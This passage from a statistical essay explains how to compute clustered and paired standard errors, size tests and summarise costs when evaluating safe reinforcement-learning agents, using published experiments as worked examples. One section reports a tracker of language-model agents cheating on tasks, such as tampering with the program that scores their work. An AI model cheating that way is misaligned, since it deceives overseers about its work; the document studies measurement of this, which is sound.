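Miller recommends a method from the social sciences that uses the observed results directly, so the tester doesn't need to know ρ. For a safe agent the steps are as follows:

1. Reduce each deployment to one number and compute the average of all n deployments.
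2. Subtract this average from each deployment's result.
3. Add up these deviations within each task.
4. Square the sum for each task, and add up the squares.
5. Divide by n² and take the square root.

Adding the deviations within each maze before squaring accounts for clustering. If all the deployments in a maze have higher costs than average, their deviations add up and the squared sum is large. If the costs vary independently around the average, the deviations mostly cancel.

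Here is a small example with four mazes and three deployments in each:

| Maze | Average costs of the three deployments | Sum of deviations | Squared sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2 | −6 | 36 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | −3 | 9 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5, 6, 7 | 9 | 81 |

The overall average is 3 and the squared sums add up to 126, so the clustered standard error is √(126/12²) = 0.94. This formula underestimates the standard error slightly when there are few tasks. A common correction multiplies the result by √(T/(T − 1)), which gives 1.08. The naive formula, which treats the 12 results as independent, gives only 0.62.

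When every task has the same number of deployments, the tester can calculate the standard error more simply by treating each maze as a single result. Averaging the deployments in each maze gives 1, 2, 3 and 6, and applying s/√n to these four numbers again gives 1.08. With few tasks, the multiplier for a 95% interval should also come from the t distribution. It is 3.18 for four tasks and 2.05 for 30, which is close to the usual 1.96.

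Researchers who have trained several agents can also average over the agents before applying the shortcut. The standard error then includes the variance from tasks, from combinations of task and agent, and from chance. It leaves out the training-run term, σ_S²/S, because all tasks share the same few runs.

Allowing for clustering doesn't always change the conclusion. Suppose the standard errors for the filtered and unfiltered agents in Kwon and colleagues' shielding experiments treat all 5,000 episodes as independent. If the 50 episodes of a rollout had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 15.7 and both standard errors should be about four times as large. The difference of 0.79 collisions between the agents would still be more than five standard errors.

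*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, computes clustered and paired standard errors from a table of individual results. Its documentation attributes Miller's threefold difference to repeated sampling of the same item, but in Miller's data the difference comes from different questions about the same passage. The same formula applies in both cases, though repeated sampling is more like repeated deployments in one maze.

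### Resampling whole tasks

The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula for the standard error. It imitates the drawing of a new set of test tasks by drawing from the tasks that the tester already has:

1. Draw T tasks at random from the T test tasks, with replacement. Some tasks will appear more than once and others not at all. With 30 tasks, a typical draw contains about 19 different ones.
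2. Include all deployments of each drawn task. If a task appears twice, its deployments count twice.
3. Compute the quantity of interest, such as the average cost or the difference between two methods.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values as the confidence interval.

The tester has to resample whole tasks, keeping each task's deployments together. If the tester resampled single deployments, nearly every maze would appear in every resample, and the interval would be about as narrow as the naive one.

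Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, because the clustered formula gives nearly the same answer with less computation. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities that have no simple formula, such as the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. However, its draws can't contain a kind of maze that is missing from the test, and if no deployment had a violation, every draw will have a violation rate of zero.

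In their algorithm-distillation work, Kwon and colleagues use deployments as the unit in some places and tasks in others. The shaded bands in their figures extend two standard errors either side of the mean, computed over deployments. If that calculation treats deployments as independent and ρ is 0.3, a band for one agent covers less than one correct standard error on each side. It would contain the true average over all mazes about 62% of the time, rather than the 95% readers would expect. The figures also pool three training runs, which puts 45 deployments in each maze and worsens the problem to the extent that all three agents struggle in the same mazes.

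For the main comparisons, however, Kwon and colleagues resample the test tasks 10,000 times. They compare A-Lag with Safe AD, the plain version of safe algorithm distillation without the penalty. Average episode costs over three training runs were:

| Environment | Safe AD | A-Lag | Difference | Does the 95% interval exclude zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid world) | 3.85 | 3.45 | −0.40 | Yes |
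| PointGoal (navigation) | 10.04 | 9.69 | −0.35 | No |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 14.77 | 11.80 | −2.97 | Yes |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 3.70 | 3.59 | −0.11 | No |
| Ant (running) | 5.55 | 4.08 | −1.47 | Yes |

A-Lag had the lower average cost in all five environments, as Kwon and colleagues state in their abstract. But in PointGoal and HalfCheetah, a different draw of test tasks could easily have reversed the order. "Lower in three environments, unclear in two" would be a better summary of what to expect on new tasks.

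They don't give the endpoints of the intervals, so readers can't tell whether the true difference in DarkRoom could be as small as 0.1 collisions or as large as 0.7. The intervals also don't account for variation between the three training runs, and in one of those runs the DarkRoom difference had the opposite sign.

### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Kwon and colleagues ran all methods on the same test tasks. In each deployment, they also used the same sequence of sampled budgets and target returns for every method. This pairing makes a comparison between two methods more precise, because a hard maze raises the cost of both but has little effect on the difference.

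To use the pairing, the tester subtracts one method's average cost from the other's in each maze, and computes the standard error of these T differences. If the task averages of both methods have the same variance V, and r is the correlation between them, the average difference has variance

(V + V − 2rV)/T = 2V(1 − r)/T.

If the two methods were tested on separate sets of mazes, r would be zero and the variance would be 2V/T. Suppose there are 30 mazes, the task averages have a standard deviation of 2 collisions for both methods, and r is 0.8 when the mazes are shared. The standard error of the difference is then 0.52 with separate mazes and 0.23 with shared ones. A difference of 0.6 collisions would be unremarkable with separate mazes but fairly strong evidence with shared ones.

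Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it requires no additional runs. His numerical example understates the reduction. For two models with a correlation of 0.5, he says the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but by his formula it falls by half, to 1/12.

The usual figures show a separate band for each method. A reader who checks whether two bands overlap ignores the pairing, which makes the difference look less certain than it is. If the bands treat deployments as independent, they also ignore clustering, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. With a design effect of 5.2, the two errors cancel if 5.2 × (1 − r) = 1, or r ≈ 0.81. The bands are too narrow for the comparison if the correlation is lower than that, and too wide if it is higher. Readers don't know r and so can't correct for this by eye, so researchers should report the paired difference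 with its own interval.

The closest pairing in the algorithm-distillation experiments is between A-Lag and the same trained network with its penalty switched off. The two share weights, tasks and budgets, so we expect their results to be highly correlated. In DarkRoom, the penalty lowered the cost by only 0.19 collisions, from 3.64 to 3.45, yet the interval over tasks for the difference excludes zero. It also excludes zero in HalfCheetah, where the cost fell from 3.89 to 3.59. In Ant, the interval lies above zero, so the penalty raised the average cost on tasks of this kind, although it made violations rarer.

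Pairing can't remove every difference between tasks. If one method does better in open mazes and the other in crowded ones, r will be low and the average difference will depend heavily on which mazes are in the test. The difference for each maze is then worth publishing, because a user with crowded mazes may want the method that does worse on average.

### Scenarios in tests of language-model agents

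Tests of language-model agents have the same structure, with scenarios in place of mazes. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often these agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

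Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the 25 scenarios belong to 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. Faisal doesn't state the total number of runs, but it can't be 25 × 5 = 125, because scores would then be multiples of 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. Some scenarios must therefore have more than one variant.

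Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. About 140 independent runs would produce an interval of this width. If Gray Swan ran the model 500 times, say, the design effect would be about 3.6.

An average cheating rate of 4.1% over 25 scenarios could mean that the model cheats in 4.1% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in every run of one scenario and almost never in the other 24. In the second case, the standard error over scenarios would be about 4 percentage points, as large as the estimate. The published interval implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. If Gray Swan computed the interval over scenarios, the cheating was probably spread over several of them. Scenarios in the same environment may offer similar opportunities to cheat, so even then the interval may be too narrow and the 11 environments might be the better unit of analysis.

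The same reasoning applies to the ranking, where GPT-6.2 Astra's score is 3.3 points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's. Both models faced the same scenarios, so the comparison should use the 25 paired differences. If the whole gap came from a single scenario, the average difference would equal exactly one standard error, which is weak evidence about how the models would compare on new scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. The gap to that model can't depend on one scenario, because no scenario's rate can exceed 100%, so it must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25.

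## How many tasks, deployments and training runs are enough?

The answer depends on the claim. A hospital that plans to use one trained agent wants to know how that agent behaves on new tasks, so its test needs many tasks but no other training runs. But "method A is safer than method B" is a claim about a training method. Anyone who relies on it will train a new agent, so the test needs many training runs as well as many tasks. Papers on safe learning mostly make claims about methods, but they often use only three training runs.

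### Enough tasks for one trained agent

For a single agent, let V be the variance between tasks (σ_T² + σ_ST² in the earlier notation) and σ_e² the variance from chance within a deployment. The average over T tasks with m deployments each has variance (V + σ_e²/m)/T. To reach a target standard error SE, the tester therefore needs

T = (V + σ_e²/m)/SE².

In the earlier example V was 3 and σ_e² was 7. For a standard error of 0.2 collisions, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.4, the requirements are:

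| Deployments per task | Tasks needed | Total deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 5 | 110 | 550 |
| 15 | 87 | 1,305 |
| Unlimited | 75 | Unlimited |

The test needs at least 75 mazes, however many times the agent runs in each one. Halving the standard error would quadruple the number of mazes needed for any given number of runs per maze. These figures are for average cost, and rare violations need a separate calculation.

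For a paired comparison of two agents, let σ_d be the standard deviation of the per-task differences in cost and Δ the true average difference. If Δ is only twice the standard error, the 95% interval will exclude zero in about half of all tests. To detect the difference four times out of five, a common standard, the standard error can be at most Δ/2.8, so

T = (2.8 σ_d/Δ)².

Suppose, as before, that task averages have a standard deviation of 2 collisions for both agents and a correlation of 0.8 on shared mazes. Then σ_d is 1.26, and the approximate numbers of mazes are:

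| True difference (collisions) | Mazes, if shared | Mazes per agent, if separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13 | 63 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 175 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 700 |
| 0.1 | 1,250 | 6,300 |

The assumed σ_d is probably about right. In the algorithm-distillation experiments of Kwon and colleagues, the interval for a difference of 0.40 collisions in DarkRoom excluded zero with 32 test tasks. This implies that the standard error was at most about 0.2 and σ_d at most about 1.2. With 30 shared mazes, a test of this kind can reliably detect differences of about 0.65 collisions or more.

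### Dividing the effort between tasks and deployments

Let c_T be the cost of setting up a new task and c_D the cost of one deployment. The whole test costs C = T(c_T + m c_D). If we solve this for T and substitute it into the variance, we get

(V + σ_e²/m)(c_T + m c_D)/C.

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on m. One is V c_D m, which grows with m, and the other is σ_e² c_T/m, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives the best number of deployments per task:

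m = √((c_T/c_D)(σ_e²/V)).

Suppose a team tests a real robot in a hall. Rearranging the obstacles takes two hours and a deployment takes ten minutes, so c_T/c_D is 12. With V = 3 and σ_e² = 7, the formula gives m = √(12 × 7/3) ≈ 5.3. If the team has 200 hours, its options include:

| Deployments per layout | Layouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 85 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 70 | 0.25 |
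| 15 | 44 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 19 | 0.41 |

Precision changes little near the optimum, so the team doesn't need exact values for the variances. But fifty deployments per layout would clearly be a mistake. After five deployments, chance contributes 7/5 = 1.4 to the variance of a layout's average, compared with 3 from the differences between layouts. Another 45 deployments could remove most of the 1.4 but none of the 3, and would use up time that could go to testing new layouts.

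In simulation, a new maze takes almost no effort to make. The formula then gives a value below 1, so the agent should run once in each maze. With 450 deployments, the standard error is 0.34 for 30 mazes with 15 deployments each and 0.15 for 450 mazes with one each.

A tester may still need to repeat tasks. Estimating V and σ_e² requires at least two deployments in some mazes. Suitable tasks can also run out. In the larger grid of the algorithm-distillation work, the training goals left at most 66 cells for test goals. Kwon and colleagues could have paired each of their 32 test goals with many obstacle maps, but mazes with the same goal would again form clusters.

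### Current practice

Three papers from 2026 illustrate the usual numbers. Two are the in-context papers by Kwon and colleagues. The third, *Beyond Hard Constraints* by Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), is on offline safe learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data without acting in the environment. They train agents for 38 simulated tasks and test each agent on the task its data came from.

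| Work | Test tasks | Repetition | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, shielding | 100 held-out tasks | 100 different budgets | Not stated |
| Kwon and colleagues, algorithm distillation | 30 or 32 held-out tasks per environment | 15 deployments per task | 3 |
| Brahmanage and Kumar | 38 tasks, none held out | 3 budgets, 20 episodes | 3 |

The appendices of the shielding paper list network sizes, learning rates and hardware, but not the number of training runs. That number matters for an ablation in which Kwon and colleagues varied the number of cost critics, the networks that predict future cost. The average cost was 1.24 collisions with one critic, 1.36 with two and 0.92 with four. The standard errors are below 0.05, so chance in testing is unlikely to explain why two critics did worse than one. But each variant is a separately trained agent. If each was trained only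 once, luck in training could explain that result and part of the advantage of four critics.

Brahmanage and Kumar divide each cost by the budget and call a policy safe if the result is no more than 1. By this criterion, their method is safe on all 38 tasks. On one of them, PointButton1, the result is 0.79 ± 2.10. If 2.10 is the standard deviation over all 180 episodes (three runs, three budgets and 20 episodes each), the standard error is at least 0.16 and the 95% interval extends to 1.1 or higher. If it is the standard deviation over the nine combinations of run and budget, the standard error is 0.7. In either case, the true average cost could be over budget. On two other tasks the results are 0.98 and 0.99, so repeating the experiment could easily give results above 1.

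### What three training runs can hide

A claim about a method has an additional source of variance, σ_S²/S, where S is the number of training runs, and more mazes can't reduce it. In the earlier example σ_S² was 0.1. With three runs, 30 mazes and 15 deployments per maze, the standard error was 0.34. Spreading the same 450 deployments per run over 450 mazes would reduce it to 0.21, but even unlimited mazes would leave it at 0.18. A standard error of 0.1 would require more than ten runs.

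Kwon and colleagues give the results of each run in an appendix, which few papers do. The table shows the average episode cost of A-Lag, their penalty method, minus that of Safe AD, the plain version. The last column gives a 95% interval calculated from the three values. It extends 4.30 standard errors either side of their mean, using the t distribution's multiplier for three runs.

| Environment | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | 95% interval over runs |
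|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | −0.57 | +0.09 | −0.73 | −0.40 | −1.5 to +0.7 |
| PointGoal | −0.12 | −1.79 | +0.87 | −0.35 | −3.7 to +3.0 |
| CarGoal | −2.60 | −3.79 | −2.52 | −2.97 | −4.7 to −1.2 |
| HalfCheetah | +0.34 | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.11 | −1.1 to +0.9 |
| Ant | −0.65 | −1.10 | −2.68 | −1.47 | −4.1 to +1.2 |

In PointGoal, where the average cost is about 10, a team with only one run could have honestly reported no real difference, a large improvement or a clear deterioration. The average of −0.35 does not show this spread. Some of the spread may come from chance in the deployments, but that chance would also vary with a new training run.

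The intervals over test tasks exclude zero in DarkRoom, CarGoal and Ant, but the intervals over runs exclude it only in CarGoal. The intervals over runs are also calculated with the test tasks fixed, so an interval that allowed for both new tasks and new runs would be wider. The evidence that A-Lag lowers cost on new tasks when somebody else trains it is therefore good in only one of the five environments.

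Another comparison in the same paper shows more directly how much training runs can differ. With its penalty switched off, A-Lag chooses actions with a network trained on the same data and with the same loss as Safe AD, so the two should perform about equally. In Ant, Safe AD had an average cost of 5.55 and went over budget in 35.6% of episodes, while A-Lag without the penalty had an average cost of 3.54 and went over budget in 21.0%. Kwon and colleagues note that training variation can cause such differences. The difference here is larger than A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD in Ant with the penalty on, even though each result is averaged over three runs.

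Switching the penalty on increased Ant's average cost, but this increase also looks less certain when the training runs are compared separately. The changes were −0.06, +0.22 and +1.45, so about 90% of the increase came from one run. The same three agents would probably show an increase again on new test tasks, but newly trained agents might not.

Agreement among three runs is also weak evidence. If two methods were equally good, one would do better in all three runs a quarter of the time. With six runs this would happen 3% of the time, and six is the smallest number at which unanimous agreement passes the usual 5% threshold. Kwon and colleagues also retrained the methods on five mixtures of training data in each environment, again with three runs each. A-Lag had the lower average cost in 16 of the 25 cases. If each case were a coin flip, A-Lag would have the lower cost in at least 16 of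 them about 11% of the time.

The formula for tasks also works for runs, with the standard deviation between runs in place of σ_d. For PointGoal this is 1.34, so detecting a true difference of 0.35 collisions would take about 115 runs of each method, and detecting a difference of 1 would take about 14. These numbers are very rough because the standard deviation is estimated from only three values. If the values are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere between 0.7 and 8.4. A team planning a large experiment should begin with about ten runs rather than three.

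### Earlier findings on small numbers of runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied how much results vary between small sets of runs on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games on which agents get two to three hours of play per game. Most papers had reported results from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small sets of runs at random to see what a typical paper would have found. Median scores varied enough to put algorithms in the wrong order. DER, for example, was probably better than OTR, although its published score was lower. Reliable medians on this benchmark needed closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

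Agarwal and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with three runs. The reason is clearest for a single average over three runs. A resample consists of three copies of the lowest value with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval always stretches from the lowest run to the highest. If the distribution is symmetric, all three runs lie on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time. For PointGoal, it would run from −1.79 to +0.87, about 40% as wide as the t interval.

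Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured coverage on a larger scale. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated experiments with 10 to 1,000 runs. Bootstrap intervals became reliable at between 10 and 100 runs, depending on how they weighted the environments, and they recommend at least 100. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs unless one was clearly ahead.

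These numbers are partly due to a demanding standard. Jordan and colleagues wanted the intervals for all algorithms to be correct at the same time, so they divided the permitted error of 5% by 8 × 14 = 112. Each interval then needs a confidence level of about 99.96%, and the bootstrap is least accurate this far out in the tails. A paper that compares two methods in one environment needs fewer runs, but three are still far too few to detect anything but large differences.

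Jordan and colleagues also cite work by Patterson and colleagues (2023) and others, which showed that comparisons depend on subtle choices, such as how researchers tune each algorithm and weight the tasks. This work proposed more rigorous procedures, including more runs, but few researchers adopted them. The papers from 2026 suggest that this hasn't changed much.

### Can researchers afford more runs?

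The main objection to requiring more runs is the amount of computing they need. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of training on a single graphics processor. Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would require 20 to 50 times as much computing as common practice. The agents in the shielding paper also need a lot of computing, with three million optimisation batches for a single agent in the grid world. A rule requiring 100 runs would exclude most university groups and push researchers towards toy problems.

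The objection is strong against requiring 100 runs but weaker against requiring ten. Kwon and colleagues trained about 300 networks for the algorithm-distillation paper, 225 of them to study data mixtures. With the same effort, they could have run both A-Lag and Safe AD 22 more times in every environment. The mixtures were worth studying, but the extra runs would have done more to settle the paper's main claim, which is about A-Lag and Safe AD.

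Some methods also train quickly. Brahmanage and Kumar report that theirs completes training and testing in a few minutes on one graphics processor, while the methods they compare it with take two to three hours. At five minutes per run, 100 runs on all 38 tasks would take 13 days on one processor. Ten runs of a slower method would take about 40 days, but they can be divided among several machines. Methods don't all need the same number of runs. If a new method trains quickly, its developers can at least measure precisely how much its own results vary.

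Comparing methods on the same trained network can reduce the number of training runs needed by removing most of the luck in training from the comparison. In DarkRoom, the difference between A-Lag and Safe AD has a standard deviation of 0.43 between runs. If we instead compare A-Lag with the same network without its penalty, the changes in cost are −0.17, −0.16 and −0.24, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. The interval over runs is −0.30 to −0.08, so three runs are enough to show that the penalty lowers cost on these mazes. Sharing networks doesn't always help, as the spread in CarGoal was larger with shared networks than without. But for any method that acts only after training, such as a penalty or a filter, this comparison needs no extra training and should come first.

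Agarwal and colleagues accept that most groups will stay with three to ten runs. They recommend reporting intervals and using summary scores that vary less between runs than the median does. These methods make better use of the available runs, but they can't show what a fourth or fifth run would have done.

Jordan and colleagues would rather change the claims, so that researchers present small benchmarks as demonstrations of what can happen instead of using them to rank methods. To find out why a method works, researchers can run controlled experiments in small environments, where a hundred runs are practical. For very large systems, where even a second training run is too expensive, they suggest asking questions that a single run can answer. An obvious one for safety testing is how the one existing agent behaves on new tasks. In simulation, a team can test that agent on thousands of mazes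 for a small fraction of what it cost to train. Although the result won't show that the training method is safe, users of that agent only need to know how the agent itself behaves.

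## How should returns and costs be summarised?

In the grid world, Kwon and colleagues obtain 24,000 episode costs for each trained agent. For their main comparison, they reduce these to a mean cost by adding up the cost over steps and then averaging over episodes, budgets and tasks. Each of these operations removes information that a user may need.

### Steps

Ray and colleagues recommend comparing training runs by cost rate, or cost per step, because it counts every unsafe step and works for runs of different lengths. They concede that a very long run can dilute the harm done early in training, and that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

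In a test, the cost rate is also misleading when episodes differ in length. One agent may reach the goal in 10 steps with two collisions, while another wanders for all 30 steps and has three. The wandering agent has half the cost rate (0.1 per step compared with 0.2) but more collisions per episode.

The episode cost avoids this problem, but it treats eight collisions in a row like eight scattered ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, show two paths with similar total costs through a forbidden zone where every step costs 1. One path stays in the zone for up to eight steps at a time, the other for up to three. They consider long stays more harmful, and propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps:

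1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the episode's length.
2. Take the largest of these values among all episodes in a batch, meaning the episodes that the agent collects between two updates of its policy.
3. Average these maxima over a stretch of training, such as the first third. To concentrate on the worst batches, average only the highest maxima.

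If both paths last 50 steps, their values are 8/50 = 0.16 and 3/50 = 0.06.

A maximum tends to grow with the number of episodes in the batch. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, two algorithms collected ten episodes per epoch and the other three collected one. If an epoch counts as a batch, the first two had ten chances per batch to produce a long run and would score worse for that reason alone. Testers who adapt the measure to deployments should give every agent the same number of episodes. They should also check that long runs are worse than short ones for the hazard in question. A robot may overheat if it stays in a hot area, but it may break ten vases by touching each one briefly.

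### Episodes

The violation rate, or share of episodes over budget, depends on the length of the deployment. Suppose an agent always goes over budget in its first episode on a new task and never again. Its violation rate is 10% if the deployment has ten episodes and 2% if it has fifty, although the harm is the same. Kwon and colleagues' deployments are five times as long in the grid world as in the running tasks, so violation rates in these environments aren't directly comparable. They also plot the rate for each episode. A-Lag's rate falls after the first episode in all five environments. Safe AD's rate in Ant falls at the second episode but then rises again, which the average over the deployment doesn't show.

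Work on safety during training has the same difficulty, and different authors use similar names for different quantities. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the violation rate is the share of training episodes over budget. In *CSPO* (2026), the violation frequency is the share of training epochs whose *average* episode cost is over the limit, excluding the first 30% of training. An epoch with the costs in Tetteh and Fleming's example, 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10, would count as safe by this measure, because its average of 10 is below the budget of 25.

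It also matters whether one subtracts the budget and sets negative results to zero before or after averaging. Ray and colleagues do this after averaging, which gives max(0, 10 − 25) = 0 for this epoch and lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. To calculate excess cost, Kwon and colleagues do it for each episode and then average, which gives 0.1 × 75 = 7.5 and prevents that offsetting.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe learning, measures how far the evaluated episode cost exceeds the budget, as a fraction of the budget, and averages this over all of training. It reports that two algorithms with similar final results can have quite different histories of violations. The equivalent for an adaptive agent is to average over the whole deployment, not just the last few episodes.

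The largest average episode cost, max over k of E[G_c(τₖ)], can differ greatly from the average of each deployment's largest episode cost, E[max over k of G_c(τₖ)]. The safe in-context objective limits the first quantity. To estimate it, the tester averages the cost of the first episode across all deployments, does the same for the second episode and so on, and takes the largest of these averages. The second quantity measures how bad the worst episode of a user's own deployment is likely to be.

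Suppose each deployment has ten episodes. Nine cost 1 and one, at a random position, costs 20. The average cost at every position is (9 × 1 + 20)/10 = 2.9, so with a budget of 5 the agent satisfies the objective. Yet every deployment contains an episode that costs four times the budget. Averaging the largest cost in each deployment gives 20. This average can never be smaller than the largest of the per-position averages, and the two are equal only if the same position has the highest cost in every deployment.

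The violation rate doesn't determine how many deployments contain a violation either. In Ant, A-Lag violates the budget in 18.4% of episodes, and each deployment has ten episodes. If violations occurred independently, 87% of deployments would contain at least one. If every episode in a deployment had a violation or none did, 18.4% would. The actual share is probably in between, because a deployment with a strict budget is likely to have several violations.

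### Budgets

Kwon and colleagues draw a random budget for each deployment. In the grid world, it is uniform between 1 and 15. An agent that ignored its budget and had six collisions in every episode would look good on average, because the mean budget is 8, but it would go over budget in 5/14, or 36%, of deployments. No user would experience that 36% rate, because a user with a budget of 3 would see a violation in every episode and a user with a budget of 10 would never see one.

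To make costs comparable across budgets, many researchers divide by the budget. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the benchmark DSRL, defines normalised cost as

(C + ε)/(δ + ε),

where C is the measured cost, δ is the budget and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. By convention, a policy counts as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1.

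Tests on this benchmark often use three budgets per task. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, uses 10, 20 and 40 for some tasks and 20, 40 and 80 for others. Brahmanage and Kumar's averages pool three budgets. With budgets of 10, 20 and 40, a policy whose cost is always 16 gets normalised costs of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.93, so the policy counts as safe, although it exceeds the strictest budget by 60% every time.

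Using a single budget avoids the pooling, but whether a policy counts as safe then depends on the budget chosen. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a budget of 10 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, while *Boundary-to-Region Supervision* uses 20, 40 and 80 for the same tasks. A policy with a cost of 15 is therefore unsafe in the first paper but safe at every budget in the second.

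Dividing cost by the budget also gives tiny budgets too much weight. In the running tasks, Kwon and colleagues draw budgets from a range that starts at zero. With a budget of 0.1, a cost of 1 would count as ten times the budget, and a few such deployments could dominate the average. Excess cost doesn't have this problem because it stays in the original units. A simple way to avoid pooling all budgets is to report results separately for strict, medium and loose ones. The grid-world test has 480 deployments per trained agent, so each third of the budget range would contain about 160.

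### Tasks

The average over tasks matters most to a user who will run the agent on one task for a long time. If an agent's violation rate, averaged over tasks, is 1% and episodes on a task are independent, how likely is the agent to complete 100 episodes on one task without a violation?

- If every task has a rate of 1%, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.
- If a tenth of tasks have a rate of 10% and the others have none, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 90%.

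An average violation rate of 1% could mean that all tasks are alike and most users would see a violation or two. The same average could also come from concentrated violations, in which case one user in ten would see about ten and the rest would never see any.

What users should do depends on whether violations are concentrated in a few tasks. If all tasks have the same violation rate, users learn nothing specific about their own task by running a trial on it. If violations are concentrated, 100 trial episodes would almost certainly expose a bad task, since the chance of seeing no violation there is less than 1 in 30,000. A user who can run a supervised trial may therefore prefer the agent with concentrated violations, but without a trial they would have a one in ten chance of a bad task and no warning. Developers could help users distinguish these cases by publishing the violation rate for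 each task, which they can calculate from the existing test data.

### How often and by how much

Violation rate and excess cost are connected by a simple identity. In an episode within budget, max(0, G_c − δ) is zero, so only violations contribute to its average:

E[max(0, G_c − δ)] = P(G_c > δ) × E[G_c − δ | G_c > δ]

excess cost = violation rate × average overshoot in violating episodes

Suppose the budget is 5 and three episodes out of 20 exceed it, with costs of 6, 8 and 16. The overshoots are 1, 3 and 11. The violation rate is 15%, the average overshoot is 5 and the excess cost is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75.

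*Enhance the Safety* reports the rate and the average overshoot, which it calls violation magnitude. The average overshoot can mislead when reported alone. If the agent in the example learned to avoid the two mild violations, the rate would fall to 5% and the excess cost to 0.55, but the average overshoot would rise from 5 to 11, making the safer agent look worse. The average overshoot is also undefined when there are no violations.

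Averaging overshoots over tasks can also mislead, because it gives each task equal weight however rare its violations are. Suppose one maze has a violation rate of 1% with an overshoot of 50, and another has a rate of 50% with an overshoot of 2. The average rate is 25.5% and the average excess cost is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, so the average overshoot per violation is 0.75/0.255, or about 3. Averaging the two overshoots directly would give 26.

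The identity explains some seemingly contradictory results in Kwon and colleagues' comparison of A-Lag with Safe AD. The table also splits the mean cost into the excess cost and the cost within budget, which is the average of min(G_c, δ).

| Environment | Method | Violation rate | Average overshoot | Excess cost | Cost within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | Safe AD | 22.9% | 2.6 | 0.60 | 3.25 |
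| | A-Lag | 18.0% | 2.2 | 0.39 | 3.06 |
| PointGoal | Safe AD | 13.9% | 30 | 4.20 | 5.84 |
| | A-Lag | 13.7% | 28 | 3.88 | 5.81 |
| CarGoal | Safe AD | 20.7% | 28 | 5.84 | 8.93 |
| | A-Lag | 16.4% | 24 | 3.99 | 7.81 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 12.3% | 20 | 2.46 | 1.24 |
| | A-Lag | 15.8% | 13 | 1.99 | 1.60 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 35.6% | 6 | 2.17 | 3.38 |
| | A-Lag | 18.4% | 12 | 2.23 | 1.85 |

In HalfCheetah, A-Lag goes over budget more often than Safe AD, but its mean cost is slightly lower (3.59 compared with 3.70) because its violations are smaller, averaging 13 instead of 20. Luck in training may explain the higher frequency, since A-Lag already had a violation rate of 18.2% with its penalty switched off.

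In Ant, A-Lag violates its budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by twice as much, so the excess costs are nearly equal. A-Lag's mean cost is lower by 1.47. As the last column shows, this difference comes from the cost within budget, which is lower by 1.53, while the excess cost is higher by 0.06. A-Lag's entire advantage in mean cost is therefore in cost that the user had allowed. Its safety benefit in Ant is the lower violation rate, which readers can't infer from the mean.

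A-Lag's penalty seems to make some violations in Ant worse. Switching it on lowers the violation rate from 21.0% to 18.4% but raises the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. If the penalty had only removed violations, the excess cost would have fallen, so some episodes must have gone further over budget. This effect, like the rise in mean cost, might not appear in newly trained agents.

The weight given to each measure should depend on the harm. If every violation triggers the same fine or an emergency stop, the violation rate is the better measure. If damage grows in proportion to the overshoot, as wear on a motor might, excess cost is better. Neither measure is enough when one very large overshoot is worse than many small ones.

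### Summaries that discard extremes

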